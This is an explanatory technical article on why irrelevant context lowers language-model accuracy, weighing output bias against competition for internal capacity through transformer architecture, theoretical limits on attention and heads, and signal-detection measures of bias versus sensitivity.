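# Why Extra Context Makes Language Models Worse: Output Bias or Competition for Internal Capacity

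## The two explanations and the parts of a transformer they concern

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, which may include a question, instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents or solved examples, it produces the words that come next. Ordinary prompts contain a lot of material that the model doesn't need to answer the question, called distractors, and models often answer less accurately when it is there. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model still works out the right answer as well as before, but the extra text shifts its output toward words and patterns in the prompt. Another is that processing the extra text uses up some limited internal resource that the model also needs to answer the question.

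In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models simple arithmetic word problems. In one, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's current age, which is 24. The researchers then added an irrelevant sentence about how old Claire's father was twenty years ago. Of the problems that OpenAI's models of the day could solve in their original form, at most 18% stayed solved under every type of irrelevant sentence. This measure is strict, because failing any variant of a problem counted as failing the problem, but the problems were easy.

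The same puzzle can also come after worked examples, which are solved problems that a user puts in the prompt to show the model what to do. These in-context examples, as researchers call them, usually help. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a test that added irrelevant numbers to worked examples but kept their solutions and answers correct. When every example had such numbers, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, fell from 50.5% to 28.2% on a set of complex word problems. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did no worse on that set.

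One worked example in the prompts of Shi and colleagues concerns apples and ends with "The answer is 12." Suppose a model answers 24 to the age puzzle on its own, but 12 when the apple problem comes first. Two different failures could produce this same wrong answer. The model may still have worked out 24, but the appearance of 12 in the prompt made 12 the more likely output. Or the model may have lost an intermediate result, Claire's present age of 18, which left little to favour 24 over a number already in the prompt.

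### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token position, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It starts as a code for the token, and each layer in turn reads from it and adds a result. What a layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

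Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of attention heads, which copy a weighted mixture of information from other positions into the current one. A head's weights sum to one, so any weight it gives to the apples is unavailable for Claire's age.

A head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. This rule, called causal masking, limits where extra context can do harm. If the apple problem comes before the age puzzle, the model processes the apple problem the same way whatever question follows, and the apple problem can affect the answer only through heads at later positions that read from it. If an unrelated passage comes after the puzzle, it cannot change the vectors at the puzzle's tokens, so any harm must occur later, as the model produces its answer.

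At the last position, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model outputs the most likely token or samples one according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and repeats. When a model writes out its reasoning, its earlier steps therefore become part of the context for later ones.

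### Output bias

Under the output bias explanation, context shifts the model's answer toward words, labels or patterns shown in the prompt, while the computation of the right answer stays intact. Suppose that for the age puzzle alone, 24 has a logit of 5 and 12 has a logit of 2, and ignore every other token. Softmax gives 24 a probability of about 95%. That probability drops to about 27% if the apple example adds 4 to the logit of 12, or if it instead subtracts 4 from the logit of 24. According to this explanation, the example raises the logit of 12, and 24 keeps its advantage over wrong answers that the prompt never showed.

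The clearest case of such an addition is contextual entrainment, in which tokens become more probable just because they appeared in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found this even with a single random word. Putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made it a more likely answer. Distracting words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and context could multiply these by 10 to 100. Even at the top of both ranges, a word would reach only 10%. Entrainment alone should therefore cause few wrong answers unless the word in the prompt was already a plausible answer, as 12 is for somebody's age.

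In the same experiments, irrelevant or random context also slightly lowered the logit of the correct answer in four of the five models. Output bias does not explain this drop, because it concerns a rise in the distractor's logit. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, although the added sentence mentions no other capital. A lower logit is not conclusive, because softmax depends only on differences between logits, so an equal drop across the vocabulary would leave the output probabilities unchanged.

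Context can also bias a model toward a way of reasoning. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put incorrect draft solutions in the prompt and told models to check each draft before solving the problem afresh. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 lost less than a percentage point. In a number puzzle called the Game of 24, solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written without one. A biased early step feeds into everything the model computes afterwards, so it is hard to say here that the computation of the right answer stayed intact.

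### Capacity competition

Capacity competition is the explanation on which processing the context uses a limited internal resource that the main task also needs. It combines four claims:

1. The model has some internal resource of limited size.
2. Processing the extra context uses part of that resource.
3. The main task needs the resource too, and needs more of it than the context leaves over.
4. The size of the resource is fixed, so the model cannot enlarge it when demand rises.

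Several parts of a transformer could be the limited resource. A head's attention weights sum to one, so more weight on some tokens means less on others. The residual stream has a fixed number of dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues liken to "memory" or "bandwidth". They expect these dimensions to be in high demand, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of internal representations, tied to words the model is ready to produce, with limited capacity and some competition for access. With these representations suppressed, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning, which is evidence that demanding tasks need them. This result doesn't show whether an irrelevant passage fills them.

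Extra context does not obviously use up a transformer's internal capacity. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, and that heads can easily write to separate parts of the residual stream without interacting. Each extra token also has its own residual stream, so a longer prompt adds storage along with the information to be stored. If capacity does run short, it is most likely to do so at the few positions where the model has to combine information for the answer.

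If the main task needs the resource, the same distractors should do more damage to harder tasks. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that irrelevant statements lowered accuracy on word problems more steeply when the problems took more steps of reasoning. In five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy on the steps fell from 43% to 19% when the number of irrelevant statements rose from one to fifteen. Competition for capacity would produce this pattern, but so might an output bias with a small chance of spoiling each step, because more steps give it more chances.

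The claim that capacity is fixed is most plausible for one trained model producing one token. When a model writes intermediate steps, it gains new positions and runs through all its layers again for each of them. If a shortage goes away when the model writes out steps, it may have been real without being a permanent limit of the trained model.

### Item confusion and the length effect

Two other problems occur in prompts with extra material, and an experiment must rule out both to distinguish output bias from capacity competition.

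Item confusion is the mixing up of similar items held in context, such as an old and a new value of one variable. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of blood pressure readings of 120, 128 and 125, followed by a request for the latest. An answer of 120 resembles output bias because 120 appears in the prompt, but output bias would favour 120 whatever the question was, whereas item confusion favours it because the question is about blood pressure. In the paper's experiment, models read repeated updates to 46 variables and then had to give the final value of each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the errors were mostly earlier values of the same variable.

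Item confusion grows with the number of rival items in the prompt, but hardly with the prompt's length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) had small models look up a code number in a long prompt. Adding one statement that gave the same item a rival code multiplied the loss (the drop in the log-probability of the right code) by 9 to 110. Neutral text caused almost no loss in most of the models. Liu calls this a competition for attention, and if attention weight is the resource, item confusion is harder to distinguish from capacity competition. A test of capacity competition is cleaner when the extra material contains nothing that the model could mistake for the answer.

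The length effect is a drop in performance caused by the number or position of tokens, regardless of their content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the prompt states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. The model answered 146 without padding. With 25,000 spaces between the problem and a repetition of the question, it wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

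Spaces are filler, a distractor with almost no content. They contain no number toward which the answer could shift, so output bias does little to explain this case. The case doesn't establish capacity competition either, because filler also increases the distance between the problem and the question, and a model may handle unusual distances badly even when it has capacity to spare. The generality of the effect is disputed. Liu found neutral text nearly harmless for one model at 32,000 tokens, though the task was looking up a code, not arithmetic.

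### Four meanings of "interference"

Researchers use the word "interference" for several of these ideas, often without specifying which. Wang and Sun use it for item confusion, and they interpret their results as a limit on working memory, which is a claim about capacity. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses it for the influence of a term's ordinary meaning when a text has given the term a temporary new one. This is close to output bias, except that the favoured association comes from training and not from the prompt. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) applies it to counting while the model carries a second task, which is the capacity competition sense. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, likewise use "task interference" for cases where a model has to count keywords or do sums alongside the main question.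 Kukreja and colleagues use the word for the loss of support for the right answer under irrelevant context, whatever its cause.

The estimated loss of capacity can depend heavily on the baseline. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measured how many pairings models could hold from a prompt, with and without interfering material. Measured against recall without interference, the models kept a median of 53.5% of their capacity, which could be reported as interference cutting capacity by about half. But interference also damaged recall when there was only a single pairing to hold, too few to test capacity. Measured against each model's own best recall under interference, the median was 96.3%. By this measure, most of the loss was not a loss of capacity.

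### Why the cause matters in practice

The two problems have different remedies. If output bias is the cause, the model still computes the right answer, and calibration can recover it without shortening the prompt, by estimating the preference that the prompt creates regardless of the question and subtracting it from the answer scores. If capacity competition is the cause, adjusting the scores cannot restore a result that the model failed to compute. The remedies are then to shorten the prompt, have the model write out intermediate steps, or use a different model.

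A remedy can work without revealing the cause of the problem. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o first recite the relevant evidence and then answer from a new, short prompt, which raised its score on RULER, a test of long-context ability, by up to 4%. A shorter prompt removes misleading words, rival items and sheer length along with any load on capacity, so some gain would be expected under all four explanations. Repeated sampling is ambiguous too. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 solutions for each problem containing distracting text, at least one was correct for as many as 99.7% of the problems. This is consistent with output bias, but a model that ran short of capacity on only some attempts could produce the same figure. Calibration is more informative, because it should help only to the extent that the right answer still has an advantage once the bias is removed.

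## What the architecture allows extra context to use up

Capacity competition can happen only if some resource in the transformer runs short. The obvious candidates are attention weight, room in the residual stream, attention heads, and layers, and they behave quite differently.

Many parts of the model can't run short when context is added. Every position passes through the same layers, with the same heads and MLPs, however long the prompt is, so a new passage takes no processing away from the tokens already there. Total computation rises, because the new positions get their own pass through the network and each head has more earlier positions to compare. Causal masking also keeps the new text from changing the vectors at earlier positions, so any shortage must arise after the new text, where the model has to retrieve relevant information from everything that came before.

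### Attention weight

A head gives each position it can read a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose the head needs one relevant token, whose score is $D$ above that of $n$ distractors, which all score the same. The weight on the relevant token is then

$$w = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+n}$$

With $D = 5$, $e^D$ is about 148, so the relevant token gets a weight of 0.60 among 100 distractors but only 0.015 among 10,000, an effect called attention dilution. Keeping half the weight on the relevant token requires $D = \ln n$, which is 4.6 for 100 distractors and 9.2 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in distractors raises the required $D by 2.3.

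That rise is slow, but Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a transformer cannot sustain it indefinitely. They assume that the input vectors come from a finite set, that the layers are continuous functions, and that the softmax never becomes an all-or-nothing choice. Every head's scores then stay between a fixed minimum and maximum, however long the input is. If these differ by $\delta$, no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows.

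How soon this matters depends on $\delta$. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model. A head with that spread can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one token in the file. But the model's largest spread was 14.8, enough to keep half the weight on one token among 2.6 million, and the largest in Gemma 7B was 32.7. The low average doesn't show a shortage, because many heads may have no reason to single out one token. The theorem is compatible with a model whose few heads that retrieve facts can still concentrate their weight on one token at any length in ordinary use.

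The same researchers trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then gave it larger sets. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights raised accuracy on 1,024 items only to 57.7%. Sharpening helps little when a wrong item has the highest score, which becomes more likely as the set grows. Every item in these sets was a serious candidate for the largest, so the experiment is closer to item confusion than to a prompt padded with unrelated prose.

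The assumption that all distractors score the same is the one trained models break most obviously. If distractor $j$ scores $D_j$ below the relevant token, the weight becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-D_j}}$$

A distractor that scores as high as the relevant token adds 1 to the sum, the same as 148 distractors that each score 5 points lower. This fits Liu's finding that a single rival code did far more damage than neutral text. A fact with a low attention weight can still affect the output if several heads fetch it or a later layer amplifies it.

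Attention dilution depends on the number of distractors and their attention scores, not on how much processing they require. A page of spaces and a page of algebra dilute attention equally if they have the same number of tokens with the same scores. Attention weight is limited, but a shortage of it would appear as a length effect or as confusion between items, so a test for the effect of *processing* the context has to control for both.

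Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, argued that spread-out attention limits a transformer's working memory. They used the N-back task, in which the model processes a sequence of 24 letters and classifies each one by whether it matches the letter N positions earlier. Earlier letters stay visible throughout, so the task doesn't require storing them. They trained tiny transformers with one layer, one head and no MLP, 50 for each N. As N rose, accuracy fell and the attention weights became more spread out. Sequence length can't explain this, because it was the same for every N. But the evidence is correlational, and most of the models with more heads or a second layer scored above 95% at every N tested.

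Two years later, Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, trained 300 of the one-layer models and found little support for the earlier explanation even in them. If the models were failing to pick out the right position, those whose attention scores separated it more clearly from its neighbours should have performed better, but the correlation between separation and performance was −0.05. Sharpening the attention made performance worse for N from 1 to 5.

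In a one-layer model, the head outputs a weighted average of letters. A linear readout of an average with fixed weights cannot detect whether two letters are the same, so the comparison has to happen in the attention weights. A second layer lets the model copy the earlier letter into the current position and then compare the two. In Gong's experiments, adding that layer removed the decline under the usual ways of encoding position. The small-transformer results are therefore poor evidence about attention in models with dozens of layers, where Gong's measurements point to a different step.

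### Room in the residual stream

Everything the model represents at one position has to fit into a single residual stream vector. A vector with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perfectly separate directions. A model can represent many more features than that with directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap adds noise whenever several features are present at once.

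Suppose a position holds the sum of $m$ items, each a random vector of length 1. To check for one of them, a later layer takes the dot product of the sum with that item's direction. The item itself contributes 1. Each of the others contributes a random amount with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{d}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the noise is 0.10 for 41 items and 0.50 for 1,025. If the layer counts an item as present whenever the result is above 0.5, it will almost never be wrong with 41 items. With 1,025, it will miss about 16% of the items that are present.

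Here $m$ is the number of items at one position, not the number of tokens in the prompt. A 10,000-word passage crowds the answer position only to the extent that heads copy its content there. But crowding makes dilution worse. Suppose a head copies a fact to a position that already holds 40 other items, so that the noise is 0.10. With a weight of 0.60, the fact is six times as strong as the noise. If 10,000 distractors dilute the weight to 0.015, the fact is only about a seventh as strong as the noise, and the layer cannot read it reliably. The distractors themselves add almost nothing to the noise if their directions are random, because they largely cancel out.

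In a trained model, the directions aren't random. Training can push apart features that often occur together, which reduces the noise, and an MLP can learn to filter out weak signals. But related items may share a small part of the space. Gong found the identity of his task's 20 letters in a 19-dimensional subspace. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.23 in 19 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in 4,096. Similar items would therefore crowd one another far more than unrelated ones, which would make crowding hard to distinguish from item confusion.

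Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that the vector at the final position, from which the model picks its next token, can lose information in the prompt. They compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once. As the sequences grow, their final vectors become arbitrarily close if the vectors stay bounded and the effect of position fades to zero with distance. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some length the model can no longer distinguish the two sequences and must miscount the tokens in at least one.

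In Gemma 7B, the researchers found that the final vectors for strings of ones became almost indistinguishable at a length of around 50. With varied digits, this happened at longer lengths. When the task was to copy a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct, even though it made the prompt longer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra tokens simply use up capacity.

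Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". The collapse theorem does not cover this case, because the last digit isn't a repetition. The researchers attribute the error to a more general loss of information, which they call over-squashing. They derive an upper limit on how strongly a token can influence the final vector. To calculate it, they add up all the routes from that token through the layers, each weighted by the attention along it. Early tokens have many routes, but the last token has only one. The derivation treats attention weights as independent of the input and predicts an effect of position whatever the text is about. Output bias could also explain the wrong digit, since 300 ones in a prompt could well make "one" a more likely answer. Hinting to the model that the digit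 was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, so it could still recover the zero at least some of the time.

### Attention heads

An attention head's output is a vector of fixed size, and several proofs use this to show limits on what a layer can do. The clearest is by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. Their prompt lists $n$ people's mothers, then $n$ people's professions, and asks for the profession of John's mother.

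In the proof, one person holds the list of professions and has to send a message to another person, who works out the answer. Each head's output in a one-layer transformer is a weighted sum divided by the total of the weights, so the list contributes only $d$ numbers per head for the sum and one for the total, where $d$ is now the size of a head's output. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, the message has $H(d+1)p$ bits. A list of arbitrary professions takes $n \log_2 n$ bits to describe. If the message is shorter than that, two different lists must produce the same message, and the layer will answer wrongly for at least one of them.

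For a layer with 32 heads, 128 dimensions per head and 16 bits per number, the message has 66,048 bits, and the theorem applies only above roughly 5,300 entries in each list. At 10,000 entries, it guarantees an error rate of at least 17% over random lists and questions. A prompt therefore has to be very long and dense to reach this limit, and the proof covers only a single layer.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied a task that reveals more about the effect of distractors. At each position, a head has to average the contents of $q$ other positions that the input names. The number of dimensions the head needs, multiplied by the bits per number, must grow in proportion to $q$. The prompt's length $N$ hardly matters, because a number of dimensions proportional to $q \log N$ is enough, and going from a thousand tokens to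 a million only doubles the logarithm. By this result, the capacity needed depends mainly on how many items the model has to combine, and items it only has to ignore add little.

The resources a layer needs also depend on how many items it must combine. In the same paper, Sanford and colleagues show that a single head working in three dimensions can tell, for every number in a list, whether adding some number from the list gives a multiple of a given value. If two numbers must be added instead of one, a single layer needs heads, dimensions or precision that grow almost in proportion to the list's length. They conjecture that this task would remain hard for several layers, but they have not proved it.

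Most results of this type concern single layers, as *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) notes, although later work extended some of them. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies an idealised transformer whose attention depends on position in restricted ways. It shows that the first half of an input of length $2N$ can affect the second half only through a number of bits proportional to $\log N$. Copying an arbitrary string takes far more bits, so no transformer of this kind can copy arbitrary strings at every length.

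These proofs count the information that a task needs to transfer. An irrelevant passage adds nothing to that total, because heads can give it almost no weight. It starts to compete for heads if the model cannot identify it as irrelevant or has to do something with it, such as keep a running count or answer a second question. Both tasks may then need the same heads at the same positions, which is the purest form of capacity competition that the architecture permits. A prompt with a second task is much more likely to cause this than a prompt with an irrelevant remark about someone's father.

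### Layers

Extra context doesn't reduce the number of layers available at any position. But a step that uses the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out before it produces a token. Two unrelated calculations can run in the same layers if there are enough heads and dimensions for both. Context makes the model more likely to run out of layers only when it lengthens the chain of dependent steps, for example when the model first has to work out which of two people called Claire a sentence refers to.

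Some tasks do need more depth for longer inputs. A finite-state automaton is a simple machine that updates its state with each token. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* cites a proof that depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough to follow any such machine through $n$ tokens. Doubling the text then adds only a constant number of layers, and an irrelevant passage has no state to follow. The paper's own result is that adding pause tokens lets a transformer of fixed depth compute more.

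Peng and colleagues also show a limit on transformers with any fixed number of layers. If a widely accepted conjecture about computer memory is true, these transformers can't reliably solve certain problems that involve long chains of deductions once the prompts are long enough. Nobody knows how long the prompts have to be.

### From a theorem to an ordinary prompt

The architecture therefore allows competition for capacity in three places, all at positions after the extra text. It can occur in the attention weights when distractors score close to the relevant token, in the residual stream when many items meet at one position, and in a layer's heads when two tasks need them at once. The theorems can't determine whether a given prompt causes any of these.

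A worst-case theorem shows that the model fails on some input, often only beyond some length. The proof by Peng and colleagues uses a random list of professions, and they note that far fewer bits would be enough if every entry were the same. Ordinary text is repetitive and predictable, and most questions about it depend on a few facts, so a model may handle it well past the length where the worst case fails. A model can also fail on a prompt well inside the limits. The communication proofs allow the best possible encoding of the message, while a real head can only send a weighted sum, and a trained model may use that badly. Peng and colleagues say that bounds like theirs often vastly overestimate what a system can do.

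The age puzzle from Shi and colleagues shows how far an ordinary prompt can be from these limits. Suppose a head has to fetch Claire's age from among 60 other tokens that all score 5 points lower. It gives the age a weight of 0.71. Adding an irrelevant 15-token sentence with equally low scores only reduces that weight to 0.66, which is unlikely to ruin the answer. But if one of those 15 tokens is the father's age and scores as high as Claire's, both ages get a weight of 0.40. Nearly all of this drop comes from the father's age rather than the added length.

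## How to tell a biased answer from a lost ability

Suppose extra context lowers a model's accuracy from 93% to 84%. You can't tell from the drop alone whether the context biased the answers or damaged the model's ability to find the right one. Psychologists handle the same problem in human observers with signal detection theory, which splits performance into two parts. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is how well the observer's internal evidence separates two kinds of case. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before giving one answer rather than the other.

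Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, not because they see less well. A remedy for one problem would not fix the other.

### Two ways to lose nine points

In a simple test, a model reads statements, half of them true, and answers "yes" to those it judges true. Each statement produces internal evidence for "yes". In the simplest version of the theory, this evidence is normally distributed for both true and false statements, with the same spread but different means. The distance between the means, in standard deviations, is $d'$. The model answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion, and $c$ is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two means, with negative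 values favouring "yes".

If $d'$ is 3 and the criterion is at the midpoint, each mean is 1.5 standard deviations from the criterion, and the model is right on 93.3% of both kinds of statement. Now put worked examples in the prompt whose answers are all "yes". Suppose they lower the criterion by one standard deviation and leave the evidence alone. The model then does better on true statements and much worse on false ones. Alternatively, suppose the context leaves the criterion at the midpoint but cuts $d'$ to 2.01. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases:

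| | True statements | False statements | Overall | Overall after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra context ($d' = 3$, $c = 0$) | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Biased answers ($d' = 3$, $c = -1$) | 99.4% | 69.1% | 84.3% | 93.3% |
| Lost ability ($d' = 2.01$, $c = 0$) | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Moving the criterion back to the midpoint removes the bias completely. Accuracy still can't exceed 84.3%, the maximum for a $d'$ of 2.01, because moving the criterion doesn't restore the lost ability. *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, a study of people doing one task or two at once, reports this kind of maximum alongside raw accuracy.

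A researcher can work out both quantities from the answers. If $H$ is the share of true statements that get a "yes", $F$ is the share of false statements that get one, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

For the biased model, $z(0.994)$ is 2.5 and $z(0.309)$ is −0.5, which gives a $d'$ of 3 and a $c$ of −1.

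Accuracy can also stay flat while ability falls. Suppose the model is initially biased against answering "yes", with a $d'$ of 3 and a $c$ of +1, so that its accuracy is 84.3%. If the context moves the criterion to the midpoint and also cuts $d'$ to 2.01, accuracy is still 84.3%, although the model has lost a third of its sensitivity.

Averaging over prompts creates the opposite problem by making a bias look like a lost ability. Researchers often balance their examples so that half the prompts favour "yes" and half favour "no". If these prompts move the criterion by one standard deviation in opposite directions, the pooled accuracy is 84.3% on both true and false statements, the same as if $d'$ had fallen to 2.01. To avoid this, researchers have to calculate $d'$ separately for each kind of prompt before averaging.

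### The same split in language models

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models that distinguished about equally well between cases that needed an external tool and cases that didn't. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of case) was 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often without need.

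The researchers also separated a bias toward an answer word from a reluctance to use tools. They asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice, and then whether it was a mistake. A model biased toward "No" would appear reluctant under the first wording and eager under the second. In four of the 16 models tested, this bias accounted for most of the apparent reluctance. The other 12 stayed reluctant after the researchers removed the bias. The same check would show whether worked examples ending in "yes" bias a model toward that word or make it more likely to judge statements true.

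A very low score on one kind of case can hide good sensitivity. In pilot work for *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial models whether people or AI systems had written a set of German chat messages. None labelled more than 16% of the AI messages correctly. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 20% to 34%, which is worse than chance, so it tended to rank the human messages as more likely to be AI-written. Too strict a criterion cannot explain this, because it affects all the messages alike. A low $d'$ in the answers also doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, since it may be present inside the model without reaching the answer.

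The most direct evidence on added context comes from *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026). The researchers gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests under different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and counted a refusal as the "yes" answer. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, and the average criterion $c$ fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Of the variation that other factors left unexplained, the type of prompt accounted for 29% in the criterion but only 8% in $d'$. Because these prompts told the models how to behave, a change in the criterion is unsurprising, and an irrelevant passage may act differently. To save money, the researchers gave the three proprietary models only 28 to 30 requests each.

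All of these $d'$ values depend on the two distributions having the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this in three small models by comparing the evidence for right and wrong answers. Equal spreads would give a ratio of 1, but his estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. At a ratio of 0.6, moving the criterion by one standard deviation of the narrower distribution changes the calculated $d'$ by 0.4, even though the evidence hasn't changed. A small drop in $d'$ after a large change in the criterion is therefore weak evidence of a lost ability.

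As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, detecting unequal spreads requires graded ratings rather than plain yes/no answers. For an open-weight language model, the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits can serve as the rating for each statement. The probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one then measures sensitivity without assuming anything about the spreads or depending on the criterion.

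Even this measure can mislead if the answers being compared change. Cacioli scored each generated answer by its average log-probability and raised the temperature, which makes sampling more random. The scores then separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, while one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. A test of added context should therefore score the same candidate answers with and without the context.

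### From two answers to many

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and treating each answer as a separate yes/no decision doesn't work. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, explain why, using a task in which a person or animal reports where a flash appeared. Separate decisions can't account for reports of the wrong place, and they conflict when the evidence for two places exceeds the criterion. In the paper's model, each place has its own sensitivity and criterion, and the observer picks the place whose evidence exceeds its criterion by the most.

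A language model's logits allow a similar split, with a bias toward an answer acting like a lower criterion for it. Let $\ell_a$ be the logit of answer $a$ without the extra context and $\ell'_a$ the logit with it. A pure output bias means that

$$\ell'_a = \ell_a + b_a$$

where $b_a$ is positive for answers shown in the prompt, zero for all others, and the same for every question. The right answer's lead over a wrong answer that the prompt never showed is then unchanged. If the model has lost some of its ability to answer, that lead shrinks.

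In the age puzzle, the right answer is 24, and the apple example shows 12. Another plausible error is 28, which comes from adding the two years instead of subtracting them. Suppose that without the example, the logits are 5 for 24, 2 for 12 and 3 for 28, and ignore all other answers. The bias adds 4 to the logit of 12, and the lost ability takes 2.74 off the logit of 24:

| | 24 (right) | 12 (shown) | 28 (not shown) |
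|---|---|---|---|
| No extra context | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| Biased answers | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| Lost ability | 25.9% | 19.9% | 54.2% |

The right answer loses the same amount of probability either way. With the bias, 24 is still 7.4 times as likely as 28, as it was without the example. After the loss of ability, 24 is only about half as likely as 28.

The probability of the right answer therefore distinguishes the explanations no better than accuracy does. Liu's measure of loss, the drop in the log-probability of the right code, has this weakness because it rises whether the rival code gains support or the right one loses it. The right answer's lead over unshown answers is more informative, but it is safer to average over several unshown answers than to use one, because an example ending in 12 might also favour 13 or other small numbers.

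### Why a fall in one logit needs a reference

Adding the same number $k$ to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^k$. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore warns that a single logit has an arbitrary baseline. Subtracting one logit from another removes any change they share.

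Kukreja and colleagues, for example, found that the logit of "Berlin" dropped by 1.1. That drop cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third only if the other logits didn't change. The same doubt applies to the lower logits that Niu and colleagues found for correct answers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities to separate changes in the answer tokens from changes across the whole vocabulary.

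It also matters which answer the right one is compared with. The right answer's lead over an answer shown in the context shrinks under both explanations, so we can't use a drop in that lead to tell which explanation is correct.

### What each explanation predicts

Item confusion and the length effect each lead to different predictions. In the table, calibration means subtracting an amount for each answer that is the same across all questions. The difficulty column refers to the loss in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer.

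| | Typical errors | Calibration | Filler in place of the context | Harder main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output bias | Shown words, labels or patterns, whatever the question | Restores most of the lost accuracy | Little or no loss | About the same loss |
| Capacity competition | Plausible wrong answers, including ones not shown | Little help | Much less loss than from demanding text of equal length | Larger loss |
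| Item confusion | Items similar to the one the question asks for, such as an old value | Little help, because the favoured wrong item changes with the question | Little loss | Larger loss only if the task involves more similar items |
| Length effect | No link to the content of the context | Little help | About the same loss as from other text of equal length | No clear prediction |

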